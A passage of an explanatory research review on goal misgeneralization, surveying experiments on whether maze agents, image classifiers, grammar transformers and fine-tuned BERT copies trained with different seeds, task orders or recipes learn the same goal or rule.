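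Ramanauskas and Şimşek's other tests of the same agents may help explain the split. When the agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, some reached the red line first in more than 80% of mazes. An agent indifferent to the other line would do so less often, so these agents seemed to be avoiding it. The researchers suggest that the agents may have treated green and blue lines as walls. A yellow line has the same green component as a green line, so some of these agents might have avoided it too. The split would then be another effect of colour encoding, but nobody has tested this.

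So "agents prefer colour to shape" is a poor summary of this game, and it doesn't hold in other mazes either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, though that paper used a single seed for each agent and so does not repeat this test.

### Is a different channel a different goal?

A sceptic could say that all these agents have the same goal, reaching the object they were rewarded for, and differ only in how they recognise it. On this view, the experiment is about perception, and two agents that respond differently to the green line are like two people who want the same brand of coffee but remember different parts of the label.

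The objection has some force, and behaviour alone cannot settle it. But under the behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralization, an agent that skilfully goes to the gem and another that skilfully goes to the line are pursuing different goals. Whether or not the objection is right, anyone who relied on both agents to fetch the same object would get two different objects, and neither agent would show any sign of confusion.

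The objection does show how small the underlying difference can be. Anyone designing this game would have listed colour and shape as goals an agent might learn, as the original experimenters did, and built a test to separate those, without thinking to list "reads the red grid" and "reads the green grid" as two different goals. Differences that nobody has thought of will tend to stay hidden, because designing a test to distinguish agents requires some idea of what they might have learned instead.

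### One run in 500

Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed stray points in many of their graphs, so they trained a larger batch of 512 agents to look for rare behaviour. These agents learned to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three grids, which gave the agents more ways to solve the task. The researchers tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and recorded its preference and skill for each pair. They then searched the resulting 22 numbers per agent for outliers, using sorting, clustering and outlier-detection tools.

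Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The other outliers were of several kinds:

- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and had a marked preference for purple lines.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid.
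- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when a maze contained two white lines, although each was exactly what it had learned to reach.

Agent-439 is the most relevant of these because it kept its skill but went for a different object from the rest. Its preference was measured over 1,000 mazes, so it can't be a fluke of testing. The frequency of such agents is far less certain. One case in 512 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The search also covered many measurements, and sorting 512 agents in enough ways will turn up some that are unique in some respect. "One in 500" is therefore a rough indication that rare exceptions exist, not an estimate of how common any particular one is.

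Even so, a small batch of runs would rarely include such an agent. If one run in 500 produces one, ten runs have a 2% chance of including one and a hundred runs have an 18% chance. A single such agent would also barely lower goal agreement. If 511 agents shared one goal and the last had another, agreement would still be above 0.99.

The white-line batch also suggests that agents are not equally likely to rely on each of the three color grids. A yellow line is invisible in the blue grid, so an agent that relied on blue alone would have gone straight to the white gem. If each agent had picked one grid at random, about 170 of the 512 should have done so. Only Agent-439 did so with its skill intact, and agents that seemed to ignore blue entirely were nearly as rare. Most agents probably combined the grids in some proportion. The seed appears to shift that proportion, but only occasionally by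 enough to change which object the agent goes for.

### How far the result reaches

Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that a 5 by 5 maze with two objects may not be varied enough for an agent to learn anything as general as "shape" or "colour". They expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between the two. Objects in real images are also rarely bright in just one or two channels, so this ambiguity may matter only in toy problems.

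The researchers expect the broader pattern to appear in larger systems, because retrained language models already differ in ways that their training scores do not reveal. They cite a study of copies of the language model BERT, trained with different seeds, in which a test for gender bias found visible outliers. Repeating their experiment on a frontier model would be infeasible because it would require training the model hundreds of times. They warn that a correct explanation of one model's behavior may be false for the next model trained in exactly the same way.

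In these experiments, the random seed set the network's starting weights and also determined which mazes the agent trained on. Two agents in the same batch therefore trained on different mazes from the same generator. This matters little for whether separate training runs diverge, since in practice they would usually differ in both respects. But these results can't show whether Agent-439 prefers white gems because of its starting weights or because of an unusual set of mazes. Testing that would require training agents with different starting weights on identical mazes.

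## Maze agents trained on different tasks in different orders

Two companies that train similar AI systems will probably use different tasks in a different order. Jason Brown and Edward Young examined how such differences affect an agent's goal in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026. They varied the training history and trained only one agent per history, whereas the gem-and-line experiment kept the training recipe fixed and varied the seed.

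### Twelve goals, one or two stages

The agents move through 8 by 8 mazes towards an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step. In the basic version the maze holds no other object, so an agent trained on a red cross could learn to reach red things, crosses, or anything that isn't a wall.

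Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal for another 3 million steps. They left out blue as a second goal because it should behave like red. Their first analysis used the resulting 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

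Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. The objects included one colour (green) and two shapes (the circle and the hollow diamond) that no agent had trained to reach. The experimenters recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

### What the agents preferred

Nothing in the training requires an agent's choices between two objects to be consistent. It could favour rings over crosses, crosses over diamonds and diamonds over rings. To check, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players from the results of their games. Each object gets a score $V$ for a given agent, and the probability that the agent picks A over B is

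$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}} .$$

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. So 24 scores summarise an agent's behaviour across 276 tests fairly well, which gives some justification for talking about its goals. It doesn't mean the agents agreed with one another, since two agents can both be consistent and have opposite rankings.

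Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the shape. The agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent that trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Of all the features, crosses were preferred most strongly and black least.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds much more than did an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern on average. Two agents that finish on the same task can therefore pursue different goals because they started on different tasks. Agents whose training covered more features also pursued more kinds of object.

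When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The training curves suggest that this happens because the agent can already earn reward by pursuing the shared feature. Reward usually drops when the goal changes and then recovers quickly, but in some runs it did not drop. An agent that heads for red things reaches red crosses from the first episode, so it has little reason to learn what a cross is. Psychologists call the equivalent effect in animals blocking. For example, a rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

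### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from the list of training tasks alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

Describe an object by a vector $\phi$ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1, and the rest are 0. The ten numbers that training changes form a second vector, $w$. Between the two is a *saliency matrix* $S$, which sets how easily each feature gains value and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. The agent's value for an object is $V(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw$, and reaching nothing has a value of 0. When a maze holds objects $a$ and $b$, the agent reaches $a$ first with probability

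$$P(a)=\frac{e^{V_a}}{e^{V_a}+e^{V_b}+1}.$$

The method simulates training on a goal $g$ with no distractor by repeatedly nudging $w$ in the direction that most increases $P+\tau h(P)$. Here $P$ is the probability that the agent reaches $g$ when it is the only object, and $h(P)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest at $P=1/2$. The first term pushes the goal's value $v$ up, and the second, weighted by $\tau$, holds it back. Learning stops when the two balance, at $v=1/\tau$.

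Each of these nudges points in the same direction, $S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g$, so the end point has a simple formula:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{v-\phi_g\cdot Sw_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\;S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g .$$

The numerator is the shortfall, the gap between the target value and the value the agent already gives the goal. When the shortfall is small, the update is also small, which is how the method reproduces blocking.

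Geometrically, the settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of exactly $v$ form a flat surface, which is a plane if $w$ has three entries and a hyperplane if it has ten. Training projects $w$ onto this surface, meaning that it moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. A second task has its own surface, and the second stage of training then projects $w$ onto that one.

When the maze contains a distractor, the update also lowers the value of the distractor's features. If an agent trains to reach a red cross with a red plus as the distractor, it can't use color to tell them apart, so more of the value goes to the cross shape.

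Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value for $w$, 57 numbers in total, to the choices of all 298 agents at once. The diagonal entries of $SS^{\mathsf T}$ act as learning rates for the features: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and for pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. With the fitted matrix and starting values of zero, the formula attributes about two thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's, which matches the exception in the agents' behaviour. The matrix also implies that training on diamonds raises the value of circles, perhaps because the two look alike when each is only 16 pixels across.

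### The same two tasks in opposite orders

In the simplest case, $S$ is the identity matrix, so all features are equally easy to learn and none affects another. If every value starts at zero and the agent trains on a red cross, the shortfall is $v$, and the formula gives red and cross $v/2$ each.

Next, the same agent trains on a red plus. It already values red at $v/2$ and pluses at 0, so the shortfall is only $v/2$, and red and plus gain $v/4$ each. The value of crosses doesn't change, because there are no crosses in this stage.

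| Training | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross only | $v/2$ | $v/2$ | 0 |
| red cross, then red plus | $3v/4$ | $v/2$ | $v/4$ |
| red plus, then red cross | $3v/4$ | $v/4$ | $v/2$ |
| both together | $2v/3$ | $v/3$ | $v/3$ |

The two agents in the middle rows trained on the same tasks for the same time, but they prefer opposite shapes. Given a blue cross and a blue plus, the first agent favours the cross and the second the plus. Each would choose its first goal over the one it trained on last. The first agent, for example, values a red cross at $5v/4$ and a red plus at $v$. The reversal remains when the fitted matrix replaces the identity. Crosses and pluses then have values of about $0.59v$ and $0.37v$ in one order, and $0.34v$ and $0.54v$ in the other.

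If the goals had been a red cross and a blue plus, each of the four features would have ended at $v/2$ in either order. Because these goals share no feature, the two surfaces meet at right angles, and moving to the second doesn't take the agent off the first. The real agents behaved similarly. Brown and Young compared pairs of agents trained on the same tasks in opposite orders and found strong order effects only when the two goals shared a feature. In those cases, agents often valued crosses much less when the cross came second.

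But the opposite preferences in this example are mild. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so $v$ is about 1.43, and a difference of $v/4$ makes an agent pick its favoured shape in about 59% of the episodes in which it reaches either object. Two agents with opposite histories would pick the same shape 48% of the time, compared with 52% for two agents with the same history.

### How much the order explains

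Brown and Young compared their method with simpler versions, using a standard measure of the distance between predicted and observed choices (lower is better). Guessing that every outcome is equally likely scores 0.368. The full method scores 0.151, and a version that ignores the order of the tasks scores 0.153. A version that considers only the last task scores much worse, at 0.204. These scores suggest that the tasks an agent has trained on matter a good deal, including the early ones, but knowing their order accounts for only about 1% of the full method's improvement over guessing.

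That 1% probably understates the effect. Order can matter only when an agent has trained on two different goals, and the strong effects appeared only when those goals shared a feature. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the first analysis met both conditions, so averaging over all the agents dilutes the effect. When the experimenters fitted the methods to one-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage ones, ignoring the order worsened the predictions by about eight times as much (0.202 against 0.185). They also concede that their method may not fully capture the effect of order, and a better method might improve more when given the order.

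Still, this evidence suggests that two developers who trained on the same tasks in different orders would mostly get agents with similar preferences. Using only the training history, the method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how it treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Training history therefore has a large influence on the agent's goal in these mazes.

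### One agent per history

The experiment used only one seed per training history, so it can't show how much an agent's goal depends on chance. Nobody knows whether the red-cross agent would still have preferred crosses if it had been trained with another seed, so we can't calculate how often agents with the same history learn the same goal.

Brown and Young reply that the many combinations of tasks provide symmetries that serve a similar purpose to extra seeds. This is partly right. Red and blue should be interchangeable, and their fitted learning rates, 4.5 and 4.8, are close, so chance has probably not distorted the averages much. But an average over many agents doesn't show how much two runs of the same training would differ. The two-stage agents are also less independent than their number suggests, because all eight that began with a red cross were copied from one trained network and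 would share any quirk it had.

Chance could easily matter more than order here. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices, instead of predicting them from its history, lowers the score from 0.151 to 0.125. That drop is more than ten times the difference between the full method and the version that ignores order. Test noise and flaws in the method must each account for some of the drop. Any differences between seeds would also contribute, but with only one agent per history, no one can separate the three.

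Image classifiers give some idea of what more seeds might have shown. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues trained 15 copies of a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. They then tested whether each copy grouped an object with one of the same shape or one of the same colour. All 15 favoured shape, choosing it 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, even though their accuracy was almost identical. If maze agents vary in the same way, the general advantage of shape would remain after retraining with new seeds, but a small difference between two particular agents might not.

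Seeds may also matter less for features that are easy to learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared the internal activity of image classifiers from separate runs. The correlation between two runs was 0.62 when the networks had learned to classify shapes and 0.41 when they had learned to classify textures, which were harder. These correlations don't directly measure which object an agent would choose.

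### Why shape won in these mazes

Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. The agents in this experiment usually chose by shape. Both experiments used the same learning algorithm, but the images differed in several ways.

The most obvious difference is size. Every square in Brown and Young's mazes is 16 pixels across, which is enough to tell a cross from a ring. In the largest of the earlier mazes, the line often vanished. The colours also differed. Red and blue each use one colour channel, so Brown and Young's agents had less room to differ in which channel they relied on than Ramanauskas and Şimşek's yellow-line agents did.

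Black goals bias the result further towards shape, because the walls are also black and an agent can't find a black cross by its colour. A third of the first-stage goals and half of the second-stage goals were black. The choice of shapes mattered too. If every goal had been a diamond, the main finding might well have been that agents follow colour rather than shape. The networks also had different designs. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which of them made the difference.

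Another explanation, from Brown and Young, is that convolutional networks, which both experiments used to process images, have a known bias towards shape. The work they cite doesn't really support this. On the same test photographs, Ritter and colleagues' networks chose shape only 45% of the time at the start of training, so the networks acquired the bias from training on ImageNet. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) produced a shape bias by training small networks on categories defined by shape. When they defined the categories by colour, the networks developed a colour bias instead, and needed less data.

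Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard convolutional networks on a task that is a closer parallel to the maze, in which colour and shape both always give the right answer. Both networks came to represent colour much more clearly than shape. Colour was also the easiest feature to read from the networks before any training. If that were a general rule, the maze agents should have favoured colour.

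The images seem to matter more than the type of network. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images relied on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Redrawing Brown and Young's mazes with smaller squares or different colours might therefore produce agents with different preferences, even with the same tasks in the same order.

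## Image and grammar tests where two rules fit the training data equally well

Image classifiers and small grammar models learn a rule for labelling or rewriting their input. They are not agents, because they don't act in a world or earn reward, so they can't pursue a wrong goal. But their training data can fit more than one rule, just as an agent's training can fit more than one goal. These networks also take so little compute to train that an experimenter can retrain them dozens of times while changing one thing at a time. This makes it easier to see than with game-playing agents when separate runs learn the same rule and when they learn different ones.

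### Every network chose colour

The clearest case of agreement comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), in which Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on pictures of one simple object against a black background. The object's colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so every picture in the first class might show a small red upright square. A network could label all the training pictures correctly using any one of the four features.

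To find out which feature a network used, the researchers tested it on pictures whose features matched different classes. For example, a small blue triangle might have the size of the first class, the shape of the second and the colour of the third. With three classes, a network that relies only on colour scores 100% when colour defines the correct answer and 33% when another feature does.

They trained three designs from 10 random starting points each: a feed-forward network, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next; a ResNet, a type of convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. All three scored close to 100% on colour, with little variation between runs. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored at chance on everything else. The ResNet made some use of size, shape and orientation,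 in that order. When they randomised colour so that it no longer predicted the label, the models used size instead.

The results were less clear-cut for photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. Networks of every design relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no feature dominated. The three features together couldn't account for the networks' perfect scores on ordinary pictures, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled. The runs produced the same ranking of the tested features, but this doesn't show that the networks learned the same rule.

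Networks that all give the same answers may still have learned a feature they don't use. In a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and both halves predicted the label. Every network they trained used only the digit, and larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to this task and examined the strongest components inside the networks instead of their answers. By that measure, the networks had also learned about the photographs. The networks agreed on which feature to use, but they may not have agreed in everything they had learned.

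### Simple rules take up more room

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour much as the forum post on simple goals did, by the number of ways a network can implement each rule. Some settings of the network's weights make it sort by colour and others make it sort by orientation, but none makes it do both perfectly. If far more settings produce sorting by colour than by any other rule, nearly every training run will end at one of them.

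To get a network that sorted by orientation, the researchers had to train it on pictures where only orientation predicted the label. They then looked at how the *loss*, a measure of error on the training data, changed as they moved the weights in random directions. The loss surface was wide and flat around the networks that sorted by colour, but formed a narrow valley around those that sorted by orientation.

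The researchers also changed the weights of each network and retrained it on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had sorted by colour did so again even after large changes. Those that had sorted by shape, size or orientation switched to colour once the change was large enough. The researchers then traced a path of near-zero loss from a colour network to an orientation network, and most of the networks along it sorted by colour.

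The theory behind this comes from work on random networks. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability that the network computes $f$ is roughly bounded by

$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a>0$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. Complex functions are therefore exponentially rare. Nobody can calculate $K$ exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues used a substitute, the size of the smallest ResNet that could learn a feature's labels with under 1% error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough.

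### Does simplicity explain the result or restate it?

Some of this evidence nearly repeats the observation it is meant to explain. The nudging test runs the same kind of training on the same ambiguous pictures from new starting points, and the result is again colour. This extends the observation to more starting points but doesn't explain why training favours colour.

The parameter counts are better evidence, because the experimenters measured each feature on its own. The order of the counts exactly matched the ResNet's order of preference, which would happen by luck one time in 24 with four features. But the counts depend on what training succeeded in fitting, so they measure how easily a ResNet learns a feature as much as how briefly someone could describe it. The two measures also rank the middle two features differently. Size needs fewer parameters than shape, but shape networks withstood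 larger nudges than size networks.

The formula is also limited because it gives only an upper bound and describes random weights, not trained ones. The bound implies that complex functions are rare, but not that any particular simple function is common. Still, it suggests how agreement between runs should depend on the difference in complexity between two rules. If the bound were exact, $a=1$, and training picked rules in proportion to their frequency, each extra bit of complexity would halve a rule's share of runs. Two rules one bit apart would split the runs 2 to 1, for a goal agreement of 0.56. Agreement would be 0.80 at three bits apart and 0.998 at ten. Under these assumptions, nearly all pairs of rules should produce near-unanimous runs, and runs should split only when the two rules are almost equally complex.

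"Simple" also has no agreed meaning. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists definitions based on the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, on low frequencies, on the number of parameters, on how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network, and on Kolmogorov complexity. Paren instead borrows a distinction between a feature's *predictivity*, how often it gives the right label, and its *availability*, how easily a network can extract and use it. This is clearer, but the claim that networks use the most available feature is nearly true by definition unless someone measures availability separately.

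Paren did control availability separately, using puzzles in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the feature less available. Transformers performed better than plain feed-forward networks when the labels were noisy, but were worse at learning long strings, even from a lot of data. So two developers using different architectures could get different rules from the same data if one rule were easier to learn but less reliable than the other. The two types of network also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

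A stronger test would use simplicity to predict something new. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. Suppose that someone has to send the labels of $N$ training examples in as few bits as possible. They can first send a rule, at a cost of $L$ bits, and then correct its errors, at an average excess cost of $D$ bits per example. The best rule is the one with the lowest total, $L+ND$. For a simple rule $s$ and a complex but more accurate rule $c$, the totals are equal when

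$$N^{*}=\frac{L_c-L_s}{D_s-D_c}.$$

If the complex rule takes 3,000 more bits to send than the simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example, the simple rule gives the shorter total message up to 30,000 examples, and the complex rule does after that. If the two rules fit the data equally well, the complex rule saves nothing per example, so no amount of data will favour it. Scimeca and colleagues created this situation, which would explain why their networks kept relying on colour.

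Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. The digit's colour was a simple but less reliable clue, and a watermark at the edge of the picture, drawn from a bank of random patterns, was a complex but highly informative one. As the training data grew, the networks changed which features they relied on in the order the theory predicted. More data helped when it moved a network from colour to the digit's shape, but it could hurt when it led the network to memorise the watermarks, which would not help in a new setting. Two developers using the same architecture but different amounts of data could therefore train networks that learn different rules.

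This makes simplicity more than a label for whatever networks prefer. But $L$ depends on the learner, so the theory can predict which rule a given kind of network will learn only once someone knows $L$ for each rule in that kind of network. The theory doesn't explain why $L$ is low for colour. A likely reason is that a network can read an object's colour from any one of its pixels, while orientation requires comparing pixels that are far apart.

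### Word order or sentence structure

In one grammar test, an experimenter can move training runs from agreement to disagreement by changing the data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024, revised 2025), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis trained small transformers to turn statements into yes/no questions. In the training examples, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so moving the *first* auxiliary (the word-order rule) gave the same question as moving the *main* one (the structural rule, which is correct English). For example, both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

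The two rules come apart for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Word order | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Structure | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

That sentence is *centre-embedded*, meaning a clause ("who doesn't sing") sits between the subject and its verb. Such sentences can't appear among the training questions, because they would show which rule is correct. But the models also had a second task, repeating statements, and those statements could have any structure.

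Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 random seeds on each version of the data. Every model was perfect on ordinary questions. When the statements contained no centre-embedded sentences, or when there were no statements to repeat, all 50 models failed to learn the structural rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the structural rule. These statements probably made the rule easier to learn, because a model that predicts such sentences word by word has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject. They didn't teach the rule directly, since the models only copied them and were never shown how to turn one into a question.

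Mixtures of the two kinds of statement gave less predictable results. When 10% of the statements lacked a centre-embedded clause and the rest contained one, some seeds led to the structural rule and others to the word-order rule. Runs that were stable late in training ended with either 100% or 0% accuracy on the questions that distinguish the two rules. In other runs, accuracy on those questions kept rising and falling while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect, so the rule a tester finds in an unstable run depends on when training stopped.

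The link between stability and a general rule holds only when the data are varied enough. Qin and colleagues also changed the number of distinct sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the models had memorised, applying the structural rule to structures they had met but not to new ones. Between about 5 and 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on the structural rule. Variety also made the runs agree when the data favoured the wrong rule. When 99% of the statements had no centre-embedding, more variety in the remaining 1% made the runs settle on word order.

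### One hundred copies of BERT

Qin and colleagues used artificial grammar data and adjusted them to make two rules compete. An older experiment found a split among models without adjusting the data in this way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer that outputs the answer.

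On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model making this assumption would say that it does. On pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%.

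On another type of pair, nearly all of the same 100 models wrongly judged that "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers", and no model got more than 4% of such cases right. One possible reason is that the two nouns appear in the same order in both sentences, so a model that had learned to check word order would still get these cases wrong. How much the models seem to agree depends on the test, as it did for the maze agents that differed only in seed.

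McCoy and colleagues think that BERT was about equally likely to reach any of many solutions, so small chance differences determined which one it reached. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for those solutions in the weights. They averaged the weights of two of the fine-tuned models in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low all the way from one model to the other, the two lie in the same basin of the loss surface, whereas a rise in between means that a ridge separates them.

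The models that did well on the word-overlap cases were connected to one another, as were the ones that did badly, but a ridge usually separated the two groups. The larger group relied on shortcuts that involve sentence structure, and the smaller one treated sentences as unordered collections of words. Models near the edge of a basin behaved a little like those in the other. More training would not have brought the groups together. On a related task, spotting duplicate questions, models near the centre of a basin moved further into it with training, and only some near the edge crossed over. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* that the two kinds of model are nearly interchangeable in their early layers and diverge only in the last quarter or so.

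These results support the idea that different rules occupy separate regions of weight space, but not that flatness determines which one a network learns. Juneja and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss surface around a model predicted its strategy poorly, while the basin it lay in predicted it much better. They also point out that research on image classifiers had almost always found every run in the same basin, after accounting for the fact that two networks can store the same units in a different order. That fits with the colour networks all learning the same rule.

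### Dominant rules and closely matched ones

Independently trained models tend to learn the same rule when it is much easier to learn than its rivals, or when the data strongly favour it. They learn different rules when the rules are closely matched. This claim would be circular if the different outcomes were the only evidence of a close match, so testing it requires cases in which researchers set the balance between the rules before training.

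The grammar mixtures are one such case. They support the claim, but they also show how hard it is to predict which mix of data will balance the two rules. The runs split when only 10% of the statements supported the word-order rule, so an equal mix doesn't necessarily make the two rules equally likely to be learned.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the balance by changing how often a misleading clue was right. They laid a texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied the share of training pictures in which the texture matched the object. They then tested networks on pictures where the two disagreed:

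| Texture matches object in training | Network answers by texture | Network answers by object |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 7% | 31% |
| 50% | 56% | 15% |
| 75% | 75% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

These are averages over two convolutional networks and three seeds. An average of 100% means every run relied on texture. The 56% average, like those from the cheese mazes, could hide a split between runs. The experiment confirms that a dominant clue produces agreement, but it does not test whether evenly matched clues produce a split.

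Park and colleagues then trained all the networks further on pictures in which texture was a highly reliable guide. After 48 passes through the data, every network answered by texture 100% of the time, including those that had earlier learned to ignore it. Once the last stage of training favoured one rule strongly enough, differences in earlier training no longer affected which rule the networks used.

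Networks can also learn an easy rule when it is less accurate than another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image networks trained from different seeds relied on a few coarse, low-frequency patterns even though finer details predicted the label better. It attributes this to the coarse patterns dominating the training signal once a network starts to learn from them, which leaves little signal for learning the rest.

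### The easier rule depends on the recipe

If one rule were the simplest for every network, different developers' models would tend to learn the same one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that had to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every unacceptable string met neither condition. The models could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check the nesting. A string such as `())(` distinguishes the two rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

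The 270 models had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer (units that relate parts of the input to one another). They were trained with one of three strengths of *weight decay*, a standard technique that shrinks weights that training doesn't keep reinforcing. Each combination had 15 runs, from five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. The number of heads made no significant difference to the rule a model learned, so each pairing of depth and weight decay has 30 comparable runs. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on the training task.

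All 60 one-layer models with weight decay learned to count, and all 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, at least approximately. Runs within each group agreed with one another, but a model from one group would usually disagree with a model from the other about a string like `())(`. Testing more seeds of one recipe would never have revealed this disagreement, and it would have made a developer using that recipe more confident that the data had only one natural solution.

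Three-layer models varied far more. Some counted, some checked the nesting and others fell in between. In some settings, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data shifted a model's accuracy on the distinguishing strings by over 90 percentage points. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on such settings, and that this complicates any explanation that relies on universally simple rules.

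Batch size can also affect which rule a network learns. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks to classify coloured digits. The networks learned the colour quickly and the digit's shape only later. Training usually adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, which adds randomness. Smaller batches made the networks rely less on colour, the shortcut. In the paper's mathematical analysis, training on the whole dataset at once similarly favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the correct feature. The analysis assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features, which may not be true in practice.

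Of the 30 one-layer bracket models trained without weight decay, 18 learned a rule that nobody had planned for. They accepted a distinguishing string if it opened with "(" and rejected it otherwise. The other 12 counted brackets, so two runs drawn from this group would follow the same rule only about half the time, compared with every time for one-layer models with weight decay. The first-bracket rule gets half of the unacceptable training strings wrong, so a list of every rule that fits the training data would have left out the one that most of these models shared. The 18 models used the first-bracket rule only on unfamiliar strings and something else on familiar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on the training strings.

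## How much pretraining decides when language models are fine-tuned

Many AI products come from a few base models, which different companies fine-tune with their own data. If pretraining determines how a model behaves out of distribution, products built on the same base model will tend to go wrong in the same way, however the companies fine-tune them. The products could differ if fine-tuning determines this behavior instead.

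McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights and found that fine-tuning alone can make models behave differently. They didn't repeat the pretraining, so their experiment can't show how much variation that would have added.

### The same pretraining, 278 times

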